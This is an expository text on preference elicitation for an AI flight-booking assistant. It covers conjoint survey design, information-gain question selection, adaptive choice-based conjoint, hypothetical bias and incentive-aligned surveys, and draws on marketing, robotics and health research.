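This design has *level balance*, meaning every level of an attribute appears equally often (here four times), so the estimates for those levels rest on the same amount of data. It is also *orthogonal*, because the cheaper flight has the shorter layover in exactly half of the questions, and the same holds for the other pairs of attributes. This makes it easier to tell whether people chose a flight for its price or for its layover.

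*D-optimality* sums up the quality of a design in one number. When every question has two options, the information that a survey gives a logit model is the matrix

M = Σ_t P_t (1 − P_t) d_t d_tᵀ

Here d_t lists the differences in attributes between the two flights in question t, and P_t is the chance that the respondent picks the first. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) explain in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that this shrinks the region of part-worths that remain plausible after the survey.

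P_t depends on the part-worths, which the analyst doesn't know yet. Analysts commonly assume that every choice is 50–50, and under that assumption the design above is D-optimal. But P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a 50–50 choice and only 0.034 for this owner's answer to question 1, so that question gives about a seventh of the information the analyst expected. Analysts can do better by using average part-worths from a pilot survey, especially for respondents who resemble the average.

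An adaptive survey can instead choose each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Suppose the owner would pay somewhere between $0 and $160 to avoid an hour of layover, and always answers correctly. A fixed survey could ask about $32, $64, $96 and $128, which narrows the figure down to a range of $32. An adaptive survey would ask about $80 first, then about $40 or $120, and after four questions would reach a range of $10, which would take a fixed survey fifteen questions. But real owners make mistakes, and a wrong answer to the first question sends all the later ones to the wrong half of the range.

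### Expected information gain

To choose questions when answers are unreliable, researchers often use *expected information gain*. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the owner's weights before the answer, minus the average entropy after it.

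Suppose an owner's aversion to an hour of layover is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the price weight is 1.0 per $100. The assistant can ask one of these questions:

| Question | Chance of yes if aversion is 0.5 | Chance of yes if aversion is 1.5 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 to save one hour? | 38% | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| Pay $200 to save two hours? | 27% | 73% | 0.16 bits |
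| Save one hour for free? | 62% | 82% | 0.03 bits |

The free hour is a poor question because both kinds of owner would probably accept it. In the logit model, owners still refuse a free hour fairly often, because the random part of utility covers everything else about the two flights. The other two questions offer the same price per hour, and the assistant has no idea how the owner will answer either one. But doubling the stakes makes each kind of owner more likely to give their typical answer. If the owner agrees to pay $200, the probability that their aversion is 1.5 rises from 50% to 73%, compared with only 62% if they agree to pay $100.

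An equivalent formula makes this easier to see:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer, which is 1 bit for both paid questions. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the owner's weights, which is 0.96 bits for the $100 question and 0.84 bits for the $200 question.

By this measure, asking about $400 for four hours would be better still, at 0.47 bits. Larger trade-offs keep scoring higher under the logit model because its noise doesn't grow with them. Real owners may not value the fourth hour the same as the first, or may never have seen such a flight, so a designer should probably keep to realistic offers.

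Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* that picking the best next question each time leads to a series no worse than planning ahead, provided the chance of a wrong answer doesn't depend on how close the options are. The guarantee is weaker for the logit model, which doesn't meet that condition.

### Polyhedral methods and volume removal

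Marketers and roboticists have both built question-selection algorithms on the idea that each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two. For questions with two options, the method of Toubia, Hauser and Simester works as follows:

1. Take all the part-worths that fit the respondent's answers so far. They form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.
2. Find its centre and its longest axis, which is the direction in which the part-worths are least certain.
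3. Take the two points where this axis meets the boundary. Each represents a possible respondent, and the program finds a product that would suit each of them on the same limited budget.
4. Ask the respondent to choose between the two products, discard the part of the polyhedron that conflicts with the answer, and repeat.

The third step makes the cut pass close to the centre, roughly at right angles to the longest axis. If the assistant knew an owner's price weight well but their layover weight badly, the method would ask mainly about layovers. In simulations, the method did well when people differed a lot and answered consistently. Toubia and colleagues also used it in a survey of 354 respondents about executive education, where it ran fast enough for online use.

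In robotics, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that generates pairs of trajectories for a simulated car and asks a person which they prefer. The program selects the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible reward weights. In simulation, it learned faster than methods that didn't select their questions.

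The polyhedral method and volume removal both treat utility as a weighted sum and choose one question at a time to narrow the set of plausible weights as much as possible. The polyhedral method also accounts for the shape of the remaining region. Its 2004 form discards every set of weights that conflicts with an answer, while volume removal only makes such weights less probable. Constructing the options is also harder for the robot, because a trajectory has to obey the physics of the car, whereas a marketer can combine attribute levels almost freely.

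The two fields show little sign of having drawn on each other. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) improved on volume removal without citing any conjoint studies, although they took a model of indifference from a 1977 paper on probabilistic choice and cited a textbook on travel demand. In marketing, Dew's *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data* (2025) cites a survey of active learning and a robotics paper on tuning parameters safely, but not Sadigh or Bıyık. Operations researchers have done more to connect the literatures. Pallone and colleagues cite the polyhedral papers, and in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) build on them and also review work on preference elicitation in AI.

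### Questions that are too hard to answer

One objection to these methods is that the question that splits the possibilities most evenly may also be the hardest to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that has only narrowed its owner's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it shows the owner one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1. The owner can't tell these apart, so the answer is nearly random.

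For volume removal the problem is built into the formula. The score of a question is

1 − Σ_q P̄(q)²

where P̄(q) is the chance of answer q, averaged over all the weights the person might have. In the flight example, the $100 and $200 questions both score 0.50, because the assistant expects yes and no equally often in each. So does a choice between two identical flights, from which the assistant would learn nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher than one with identical options. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck before finding that maximum.

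Information gain avoids this failure because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the person. If two flights are identical, the owner chooses at random, and that randomness accounts for all of the assistant's uncertainty about the answer, so the gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users. The users gave an average of about 3 wrong answers when the program maximized information gain and between 5 and 6 when it maximized volume removal. The program also learned their weights faster with information gain. Letting users answer "about equal" reduced the errors further under both rules. Real people in a small study also found the information-gain questions easier. Later work from the same group, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), also uses information gain.

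Toubia, Hauser and Simester had anticipated part of the objection. They distinguish a question whose answer the analyst can't predict from one where the respondent is indifferent between the answers. The $200 question is the first kind, since each possible owner clearly leans one way or the other. The polyhedral method tends to find such questions because it cuts across the longest axis, which leaves many of the possible respondents far from the cut.

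The 2004 method's more serious weakness was that it treated every answer as correct, so one early mistake permanently rules out the respondent's true part-worths. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, fixed this by assuming that respondents pick their preferred option only with some fixed probability. If that probability is 80% and a question splits the region in half, part-worths that fit the answer become four times as probable as the others, but none are ruled out. The change improved accuracy in simulations where respondents made many errors, and the new questions looked promising compared with existing methods in a field experiment with over 2,200 wine consumers. Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues (2007), in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, used a different method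 to make questionnaires robust to errors, and it also outperformed existing methods, both in simulations and with 500 people online.

A program that allows for errors will avoid hard questions only if its model predicts more errors when the options are close, as the logit model does. If the model instead assumes that people err 20% of the time on every question, then every evenly split question gives 0.28 bits, including the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The program also needs a reasonable estimate of the owner's noise level, because if it overestimates the owner's consistency, it will ask for distinctions the owner can't make. Choices alone can't separate the noise level from the strength of the owner's preferences.

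### When a question is worth asking

Bıyık and colleagues also assign each question a penalty and stop asking when no question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty. This requires deciding how large a penalty one bit of information justifies, and there is no natural answer, because the same fact about an owner can be useful for one booking and useless for another.

Suppose again that the owner values an hour at either $50 or $150, and that tonight the assistant can book a flight with an hour less of layover for an extra $100. The shorter flight would leave the owner either $50 better off or $50 worse off, so if the assistant doesn't ask anything, the owner gains nothing on average whichever flight it books. If it first asks the question about paying $200 for two hours and acts on the answer, the owner gains about $12 on average. If the shorter flight instead costs only $30 extra,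 the owner should take it at either valuation, so the question is worth nothing for this booking, although it still yields 0.16 bits of information.

Vayanos and colleagues choose the questions that will let them make a recommendation with the smallest possible worst-case regret, meaning the utility lost compared with the best option. They do this without putting probabilities on the weights. In simulations, their method gave better worst-case recommendations than existing ones. They also illustrated it with the choice of a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning robot rewards from comparisons, also offers regret as an alternative to information gain.

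An assistant that will book flights for years has reason to ask some questions that help with the current booking and some that help with later ones. The answer to a question about layovers may not affect tonight's booking but may determine the next ten. However, the assistant can often wait to ask until a real booking depends on the answer, when the owner also has more reason to think about it.

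### Must-have rules and the stages of ACBC

All these methods assume that enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another, but some owners have constraints that nothing can offset. A parent who takes a child to school at 8:30 can't take a 6 a.m. flight at any price. If the assistant represents this constraint as a part-worth of −3.0, it will book the early flight whenever doing so saves more than $300. Hierarchical Bayes makes the error worse by pulling the part-worth towards that of travellers who merely dislike getting up early.

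*Adaptive choice-based conjoint* (ACBC), the most widely used adaptive form of CBC, tries to find such rules before it measures trade-offs. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues describe its stages, which would look like this for flights:

1. **Configuring an ideal product.** The owner puts together the flight they would like best, seeing what each feature adds to the price.
2. **Screening.** The program shows flights that differ slightly from this one, and the owner marks each as a possibility or not. The program also repeatedly asks the owner which features they must have and which they could not accept. Later flights respect those rules.
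3. **A knockout tournament.** The flights that the owner marked as possible compete in small groups. The owner has to pick one each time, and the winners meet until one is left.
4. **Calibration (optional).** The owner rates how likely they would be to buy several of the flights. This helps estimate the value of buying nothing, but researchers haven't thoroughly tested whether it is worthwhile.

Fixed surveys often show respondents several options they would never consider, and an answer of "none of these" gives little information about how they trade one attribute for another. Screening removes those options. Because the tournament contains only acceptable flights, its choices are closer and the analyst learns more about trade-offs. In hypothetical surveys, ACBC has also predicted choices better than ordinary CBC.

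Screening is useful to an assistant mainly because it lets the assistant remove flights before scoring them. A very cheap flight at an unacceptable hour then can't be chosen for its price, which protects the owner from the optimizer's curse where it would do most harm.

The main risk is that people state rules they don't have. Someone who rejects every early flight in a survey may be thinking of a $50 saving but would gladly get up at five to save $400. In ACBC, a stated rule also shapes the questions that follow, so the program stops showing the flights that could expose the mistake. Unlike a survey, which ends after one session, an assistant might apply the wrong rule for years. A rule the assistant is missing is easier to notice, because the owner gets a booking they can't use.

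Screening therefore suits an assistant, but the assistant shouldn't treat the owner's rules as permanent. It could test a rule with an ordinary choice question that has high stakes, such as whether the owner would break the rule to save $300. It could also occasionally tell the owner what they have given up by keeping a rule, and ask again when no flight satisfies all the rules. Some rules apply only to certain trips. A parent's 8:30 limit, for example, may not hold during school holidays. The full set of stages is long for a single booking, and long interviews can do harm, but the assistant could spread the stages over several trips and use real flights.

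### Questions written by language models

Calculating expected information gain can't reveal that a model is missing an attribute such as refundability, because a question about that attribute has no expected gain under the model. An owner who can answer in their own words might mention it.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people using a framework they called *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). Depending on the condition, the model made up examples for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. The 388 participants spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments of new cases. The interviews were often more informative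 than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Participants reported less effort, and the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 an explicit way to work out which question would be most informative, which it had lacked. In the system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles and ranks them by likely importance. A Bayesian program keeps a probability distribution over the user's weights on these features and finds the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 puts the comparison into words, with an invented article to illustrate each option, and the program updates its distribution after the user answers.

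About 40 people tried each method, and OPEN outperformed the earlier methods overall. When the same Bayesian program made the predictions, OPEN's questions were more useful than comparisons that GPT-4 chose without calculating information gain. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. This fits the later finding by Qiu and colleagues that off-the-shelf models barely learned from a user's repeated flight choices. In part of the study, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise comparisons, presumably because one free answer can cover several features. OPEN lacks that advantage, and its list of ten features is fixed before the user answers anything.

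By 2025, researchers were also choosing questions adaptively without a list of named features. Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization method asks users to compare whole responses, and picks the comparisons based on the uncertainty in its estimates of the user's weights on learned features. Its tests with simulated users and real volunteers measured the whole system, so they don't show how much the choice of questions contributed. In marketing, Dew developed an adaptive survey for products that shoppers know mainly from photographs and text. The survey chooses each item based on the uncertainty in its model's estimates of the respondent's tastes.

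Methods like these still need several comparisons to find out that an owner prefers refundable tickets, which the owner could have said in a sentence. An assistant can ask an open question first, add the attributes and rules the owner mentions to its preference model, and then use comparisons to find out how much the owner values each attribute.

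## Consumer experiments on hypothetical and consequential choices

An owner who says they would pay $200 to save two hours of travel doesn't have to pay it. Hypothetical bias is the gap between answers like this and choices that will be carried out, and it can distort an assistant's estimates of the owner's preferences.

Hypothetical surveys can overstate willingness to pay. People spend imaginary money more easily than their own, so a survey can give price too small a weight. Suppose the owner's true price weight is 1.0 per $100, but their answers suggest 0.83. If the other weights are right, the assistant will value avoiding an hour of layover at $60 instead of $50, and avoiding an early start at $96 instead of $80. It will still rank flights correctly when they cost the same, but when prices differ it may pay too much for convenience.

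The other is a distortion of the remaining weights relative to one another. A respondent in a hurry may look only at prices and layovers, so the survey gives early departures a weight near zero. Correcting the price weight won't restore the missing 0.8. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues report that people typically rush through ordinary CBC surveys and rely on shortcuts. They also cite evidence that respondents look more closely at the less important features when their choices have real consequences.

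### How much people overstate what they would pay

To measure how much people overstate what they would pay for a product, researchers compare the amount people say they would pay with the amount they will actually pay. Researchers often measure the actual amount with a lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. Each participant names the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount named, the participant must buy the product at the drawn price. Otherwise, they can't buy it.

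Suppose a seat upgrade is worth $50 to someone. If they name $70 and the drawn price is $60, they pay $60 for something worth $50. If they name $40 and the drawn price is $45, they miss a purchase that would have left them $5 better off. Naming $50 avoids both mistakes.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for a consumer product or service. Across 115 comparisons, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, though they understated it in 16 of them.

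If the same percentage applies to an hour of layover, the assistant will estimate that the owner would pay about $60 to avoid it, when the true figure is $50. It will then book a flight that saves an hour for an extra $58, which the owner would have refused, and leave the owner $8 worse off. It will make the same mistake whenever the extra cost is between $50 and $60.

Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is for whole products. It applies to the value of an hour only if the error is in the price weight. In a conjoint study, the estimate of the most a person would pay for a flight depends on both the price weight and the utility of not buying anything. Suppose a flight is worth $300 to the owner and an hour is worth $50. Estimating the price weight as 0.83 instead of 1 raises the flight's estimated value to about $360 and the hour's to $60. Underrating the utility of staying at home by 0.6 also raises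 the flight's estimated value to $360, but leaves the hour's at $50. The second error would not affect the choice of flight for an owner who has to travel anyway.

The size of the bias also varied with the product and with how researchers asked. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts these overstatements:

| Situation | Direct question | Indirect method, such as conjoint |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods, mixed sample of people | 9% | 19% |
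| Specialty goods, which take a lot of searching | 28% | 40% |
| Everyday goods, students only | −2% | 7% |
| Everyday goods, practice rounds before the real payment | 33% | 46% |

Practice before the real payment can't change what people say hypothetically, so the result in the last row presumably reflects a change in what they bid when the money is real. Part of the measured bias therefore depends on how researchers establish the "true" price.

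The gap between the two columns contradicts the usual advice in marketing, which is to use conjoint analysis because people can't name a sensible price. It also fits badly with the claim in *Preference Measurement* that people who name a price directly tend to name one that is too low, since only 12 of the 85 comparisons that used direct questions came out low. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people who answer a long series of choices may pick almost at random the first time and then stay consistent with that answer. Respondents may also focus on whether an option is cheaper than the ones next to it and give little thought to its actual price.

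Conjoint may not actually be worse, however. Of the 115 comparisons, 30 used an indirect method for the hypothetical figure, but only nine used one for the real figure. At least 21 therefore compared a hypothetical conjoint survey, or a similar indirect method, with a real auction, lottery or other direct measure, so both the method and the stakes differed. Schmidt and Bijmolt adjust for this statistically, but they have only nine cases with an indirect real measure to base the adjustment on.

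Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, had avoided the problem by including only studies that used the same method for hypothetical and actual values. They found less bias when people made choices than when they named amounts. Their choice category doesn't test conjoint alone either, because it also contains yes-or-no questions and referendums, and some of their studies concern public goods. It is still unclear whether a designer would get less of this bias by asking an owner to name a price or to choose between flights.

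Murphy and colleagues' 83 observations had a median ratio of stated to real values of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60, because a few ratios were very large. The ratio also grew with the stated amount. In their simplest model, it is about 1.8 for a stated value of $7 and about 2.6 for $27. Schmidt and Bijmolt found only a slight increase with a product's value. If people do overstate larger sums more, that is a reason not to choose ever larger trade-offs, such as $400 for four hours, just because their expected information gain is higher.

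### Making survey answers count

*Incentive alignment* means giving survey answers consequences, so that people do best by answering truthfully. Researchers do this in three main ways in conjoint studies.

In the direct mechanism, which is the simplest, the researcher draws one of the respondent's choice questions at random, gives them the option they picked and charges them its price, usually out of money the researcher has provided. Since any question could be drawn, the respondent should answer each as if it will be. The drawback is that every product in the survey has to exist, and a flight survey built from combinations of attribute levels will include flights that no airline sells.

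Ding's *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (2007) reduced the requirement to one real product. The researcher estimates each respondent's part-worths, uses them to calculate the most that person would pay for the product, and enters that amount as a bid in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. Ding showed that truthful answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent can expect to gain by answering falsely if the others are truthful. But people have trouble understanding a lottery in which their bid is calculated by a statistical model.

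*A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (Dong, Ding and Huber, 2010) therefore proposed a mechanism called RankOrder. The researcher prepares a hidden list of at least two real products. After the survey, the researcher uses the respondent's part-worths to predict how they would rank the products, and gives them the top-ranked one. This method doesn't require the researcher to estimate how much the respondent values money.

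### Do incentives improve predictions?

Researchers usually test these mechanisms with a *holdout task*, a choice that they leave out when fitting the model and then try to predict. This task has real consequences for everyone, including the people whose survey was hypothetical. The *hit rate* is the share of people whose choice the model predicted correctly.

Ding and colleagues (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran the first such comparison in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. They predicted which of 20 dinner specials, if any, each customer would choose. The hit rate was 26% after a hypothetical survey and 48% after one that used the direct mechanism. With about 27 people in each group, the difference is roughly six customers. A second experiment, with 30 snacks, produced a smaller rise, from 13% to 18%.

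Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list 18 comparisons of this kind from earlier research. In those with fewer than 60 people per group, the change in hit rate ranged from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of 48. The results of the two largest studies were much closer to each other. Incentives raised the hit rate from 49% to 59% for music streaming (478 people per group) and from 24% to 33% for smartwatches (263 per group).

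A later meta-analysis, *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025), covers 134 effect sizes from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants. Schramm found that incentives raise the hit rate by 12%, which could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A hit rate of 25% would rise to 28% on the first reading and to 37% on the second. The second reading fits the earlier studies better, because the median gain across the 18 comparisons was about 12 percentage points, which was more than a third in relative terms.

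The gain was larger for durable goods and services than for goods that people use up quickly, and it rose with the chance that an answer would be carried out. *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, from Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, reports that the gain was also larger in adaptive choice-based conjoint (ACBC). Mechanisms that use an estimate of the respondent's part-worths, such as RankOrder, helped as much as the direct mechanism, although many researchers had expected them to do worse.

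Even a small chance that an answer will have consequences can make a difference. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, showed 448 people sets of four video games with their prices. In each set, participants marked the games they were most and least likely to buy and indicated which ones they would consider buying. Everyone had a 1-in-40 chance of winning a game plus the rest of a €55 budget. For half the participants, the survey answers could determine which game they won, while for the others only the test choices could.

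Participants made three test choices among 7 to 11 games, with the option of buying nothing. The average hit rate was 64% or 66% with incentives and 46% or 50% without, depending on the version of the survey. People in the hypothetical groups also overstated how likely they were to buy any game. Schramm and Lichters registered the experiment in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable analysis afterwards.

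### Incentives and adaptive questions together

Incentives make people take a question more seriously, and an adaptive survey asks more relevant questions. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues tested whether these benefits add up when the two are combined. Earlier studies gave reason to doubt it, since they had combined incentives with other improvements, such as realistic pictures or a game format, and found no extra benefit from using both.

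In the first of four experiments, 278 people, mostly students, configured or chose pizza menus from a local restaurant, and each received a voucher for a pizza plus whatever was left of €15. In the incentive-aligned groups, a virtual coin toss decided whether the pizza came from the survey or from the test choice. If it came from the survey, participants who did choice-based conjoint (CBC) got the option they had chosen in a randomly drawn question, and those who did adaptive choice-based conjoint (ACBC) got the winner of their final tournament.

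The food processor experiment was the only one to compare all four combinations. Each of 422 people took one version of the survey, with a 1-in-30 chance of winning a food processor and the rest of €400. Another 107 people took no survey and made only the test choices. This table gives the hit rates from all four experiments:

| Test choice | Random guess | CBC, hypothetical | CBC, incentives | ACBC, hypothetical | ACBC, incentives |
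|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pizza menus | 6% | | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| 12 PlayStation bundles or none | 8% | | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| 10 food processors | 10% | 19% | 26% | 38% | 41% |
| 6 food processors | 17% | 26% | 34% | 39% | 50% |
| 6 food processors or none | 14% | 23% | 37% | 35% | 46% |
| 9 fitness trackers | 11% | | | 36% | 45% |

ACBC with incentives had the highest hit rate in every test. With about 100 people per group, many of the individual gaps could be due to chance, including those between 38% and 41% and between 19% and 26%. Across the three food processor tests combined, both incentives and adaptive questions improved predictions, and neither reduced the benefit of the other. ACBC without incentives and CBC with them did about equally well.

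Some of these tests also help separate the two effects of hypothetical bias. When people must pick one of ten food processors, an estimate of whether they want one at all does not help predict their choice. Predictions can improve only if the weights on features and price are more accurate or less noisy. Incentives therefore seem to have improved these weights, not just the estimate of general demand.

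Incentives had little effect on how well the food processor study predicted product rankings. Participants also ranked six products, with a higher chance of winning the ones they placed higher. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.29 for hypothetical CBC and 0.31 for CBC with incentives. For ACBC, it was 0.42 without incentives and 0.41 with them. An assistant booking a flight mainly needs to predict the user's top choice, but it needs the rest of the ranking if that flight sells out.

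Incentives and adaptive questions appear to improve the survey in different ways. With incentives, people spent about 5% longer on each question, and in ACBC they spent most of the extra time in the early stages, where they configured their ideal product and screened others. Adaptive questions made the survey more enjoyable and the answers more consistent. Relative to the noise, the weights were about 50% larger than in CBC. In the flight example, an increase of that size would raise the chance of choosing flight A from 79% to 88%.

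Prices tell a different story from hit rates. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues estimated the most that a typical participant would pay for a food processor, averaged over all the possible versions:

| Survey | Hypothetical | With incentives |
|---|---|---|
| CBC | €370 | €357 |
| ACBC | €193 | €169 |

Incentives lowered the estimate by 4% in CBC and 12% in ACBC, while switching from CBC to ACBC roughly halved it. Both CBC estimates are extrapolations, because they exceed €351, the highest price in any CBC question. The experiment did not separately measure what participants would actually pay, and the €169 estimate may also be wrong. But CBC with incentives and ACBC without them predicted choices about equally well, yet gave prices that differed by a factor of almost two.

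Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues think that CBC, with or without incentives, fails to capture how attractive people find buying nothing. This error doesn't change the estimated value of an hour of layover, so it would do little harm to an assistant that chooses between flights for a necessary trip. It would do a great deal of harm to one that decides whether its owner wants a food processor. The second assistant would also benefit from the optional last stage of ACBC, in which people rate how likely they are to buy. Adding that stage raised the hit rate by 12 percentage points for the PlayStation bundles and by 5 for the food processors, in tests where people could decline to buy.

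### Market shares and individual choices

When people chose among ten food processors, the best method predicted the wrong product for 59% of them. These errors may matter less to a manufacturer that only needs to predict each product's share of sales. When Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues used the same survey data to predict what share of the separate group of 107 people would choose each product, the predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

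Both results can be true because individual errors cancel out. Suppose a model predicts that 50 of 100 travellers will choose flight A and 50 will choose flight B. If 20 people in each group choose the other flight, the model forecasts the market shares exactly but is wrong about 40 people.

The share predictions are also less accurate than they look. With ten products, the average share is 10%, so an error of 3.4 points is about a third of that. With only four food processors to choose from, the average error was between 11 and 16 points, depending on the method.

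Hit rate and share error can rank methods differently. In the test with ten products, adding incentives to CBC raised the hit rate from 19% to 26%, but it also raised the share error from 3.7 to 4.9 points. On those results, a marketer would have chosen the hypothetical survey and the designer of a personal assistant the one with incentives. A method's success at forecasting markets is therefore only weak evidence that it suits an assistant. Hit rates are more useful to designers, and measures of the losses that individuals suffered are better still.

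Hit rates also have the weakness of counting every miss equally. If an owner's two favourite flights are almost equally good, booking the second makes little difference to them. In the ranking test, the best method's predicted favourite had an average rank of 2.3 out of six, compared with 2.9 for hypothetical CBC and an expected 3.5 for random guessing. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues also deliberately made the first test choice hard, to leave room for differences between methods, whereas a real search often turns up one flight that is clearly better than the rest.

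Still, a 41% hit rate is too low for an assistant to book a flight without asking when the options differ in ways the owner cares about. The assistant could instead show the owner its top three flights, which fails only when it ranks the owner's favourite fourth or lower. The owner's pick is also a consequential choice rather than a hypothetical one.

### Carrying out one of the owner's answers

Incentives in a consumer study cost money because the researcher has to give products away. An AI assistant avoids this expense when its owner already plans to buy something, such as a flight. If the assistant offers two flights that are really on sale and books the one the owner prefers, the choice is fully consequential. However, this method yields only one answer per trip.

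The direct mechanism would yield more. The assistant could ask five questions about available flights, draw one at random and book whatever the owner chose in it. But the owner would then get the better flight of a random pair, which may not include the best flight on sale. Suppose the best flight appears in one of the five questions, and the owner's picks in the other four are worth $40 less to them on average. Booking from a random question then costs the owner an expected $32. A well-timed question in the earlier example, where the assistant didn't know whether an hour was worth $50 or $150, was worth only about $12.

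If the assistant books the owner's answer to a randomly drawn question on only one trip in 40, and otherwise books the best flight it can find, the expected cost falls to $0.80 a trip. Schramm and Lichters' participants responded to odds like these, though Schramm's meta-analysis suggests that longer odds weaken the effect. However, the researchers paid for the prizes, so the worst outcome for participants was winning nothing. An owner would occasionally pay for a flight that both they and the assistant knew was second-rate. Some owners might accept that in exchange for fewer mistakes later, but the assistant would need their agreement beforehand.

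RankOrder suits an assistant better, because an assistant that books from its own estimates already works in nearly the same way. The owner answers questions, the assistant estimates their part-worths, and the owner receives the flight that scores highest on those part-worths, from a list they may never see. Nobody has to book an inferior flight on purpose. Since indirect mechanisms worked as well as the direct one in Schramm's meta-analysis, it may be enough for the assistant to say truthfully that it will use the answers to choose the next flight. In the fitness tracker experiment, RankOrder raised the hit rate from 36% to 45%, even though participants had only a 1% chance of winning.

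This depends on the owner seeing the connection. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues warn that indirect mechanisms can look like a black box, especially when the reward comes long after the survey. An owner who answers questions in March about a flight in September may not answer carefully. Shrinkage is another problem, because the assistant will keep underestimating how much an owner dislikes layovers if they dislike them far more than most people do. That owner may learn to exaggerate, and their answers would then be untruthful even though they are consequential.

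Some choices can't be carried out just to give people an incentive to answer carefully. Such incentives are impractical for cars because of the cost, impossible for products that don't exist yet, and often illegal for prescription drugs. The same problem arises when an assistant asks about accepting a job offer or sending an angry email, because the harm from one wrong action would outweigh anything the assistant learned. Free cancellation makes a random booking safer, but it also gives the owner less reason to answer carefully, because the owner can undo the booking.

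For these decisions the assistant has to work with hypothetical answers, but it can ask better questions. Adaptive choice-based conjoint (ACBC) without incentives did about as well as choice-based conjoint (CBC) with them. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*, also recommend *dual response* where incentives are not feasible. Respondents first pick the best option and then say whether they would really buy it. This improved predictions too.

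The assistant could also discount what the owner says. Dividing by 1.21, the average overstatement, turns a stated $60 for an hour of layover into about $50. But if this owner's true figure is $60, the assistant will refuse upgrades that they want. It would be safer for the assistant to pay up to $50 without asking, refuse anything above $60, and consult the owner when a flight falls in between. The owner would then be answering about a flight that the assistant is ready to book.

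## Stated choices compared with later behaviour

A holdout task usually comes minutes after the survey and looks much like it. Wlömert and Eggers used a harder test in *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*. They surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a new streaming service launched, then contacted them again five months after the launch to find out who had signed up. Adding either incentives or dual response to ordinary choice-based conjoint improved its predictions of sign-ups. Combining the two did not improve the predictions further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of willingness to pay.

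During those five months, respondents could see advertisements, hear from friends or forget about the service. An assistant faces a similar gap when it acts on answers its owner gave months earlier.

### Predicting acceptance and refusal

Health researchers can often check survey answers against medical records, which show who later accepted a vaccine or a test. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies that compared each person's survey answers with their later choices. Predictions based on the surveys were correct for 75% of 844 real choices. But 76% of the people accepted what they were offered, so predicting acceptance for everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

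Quaife and colleagues report two separate measures:

- **Sensitivity** was 88%. Among people who accepted in reality, the surveys had predicted acceptance for 88%.
- **Specificity** was 34%. Among people who refused in reality, the surveys had predicted refusal for only 34%.

Low sensitivity would make an assistant miss actions its owner would have welcomed, while low specificity would lead it to take actions its owner would have refused. If it acted on predictions as accurate as these, it would take about two thirds of the actions its owner didn't want.

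How far the assistant can trust a particular prediction also depends on how often its owner accepts proposals. If the owner would accept 76% of them, then with the pooled figures a prediction of acceptance is right 81% of the time and a prediction of refusal 47% of the time. If the owner would accept only 20%, these predictions are right 25% and 92% of the time, respectively. Quaife and colleagues conclude that predictions of acceptance are more reliable, but this holds only where most people accept. In a study of pharmacy health checks, which few people took up, about a third of predicted acceptances were right, compared with about nine in ten predicted refusals.

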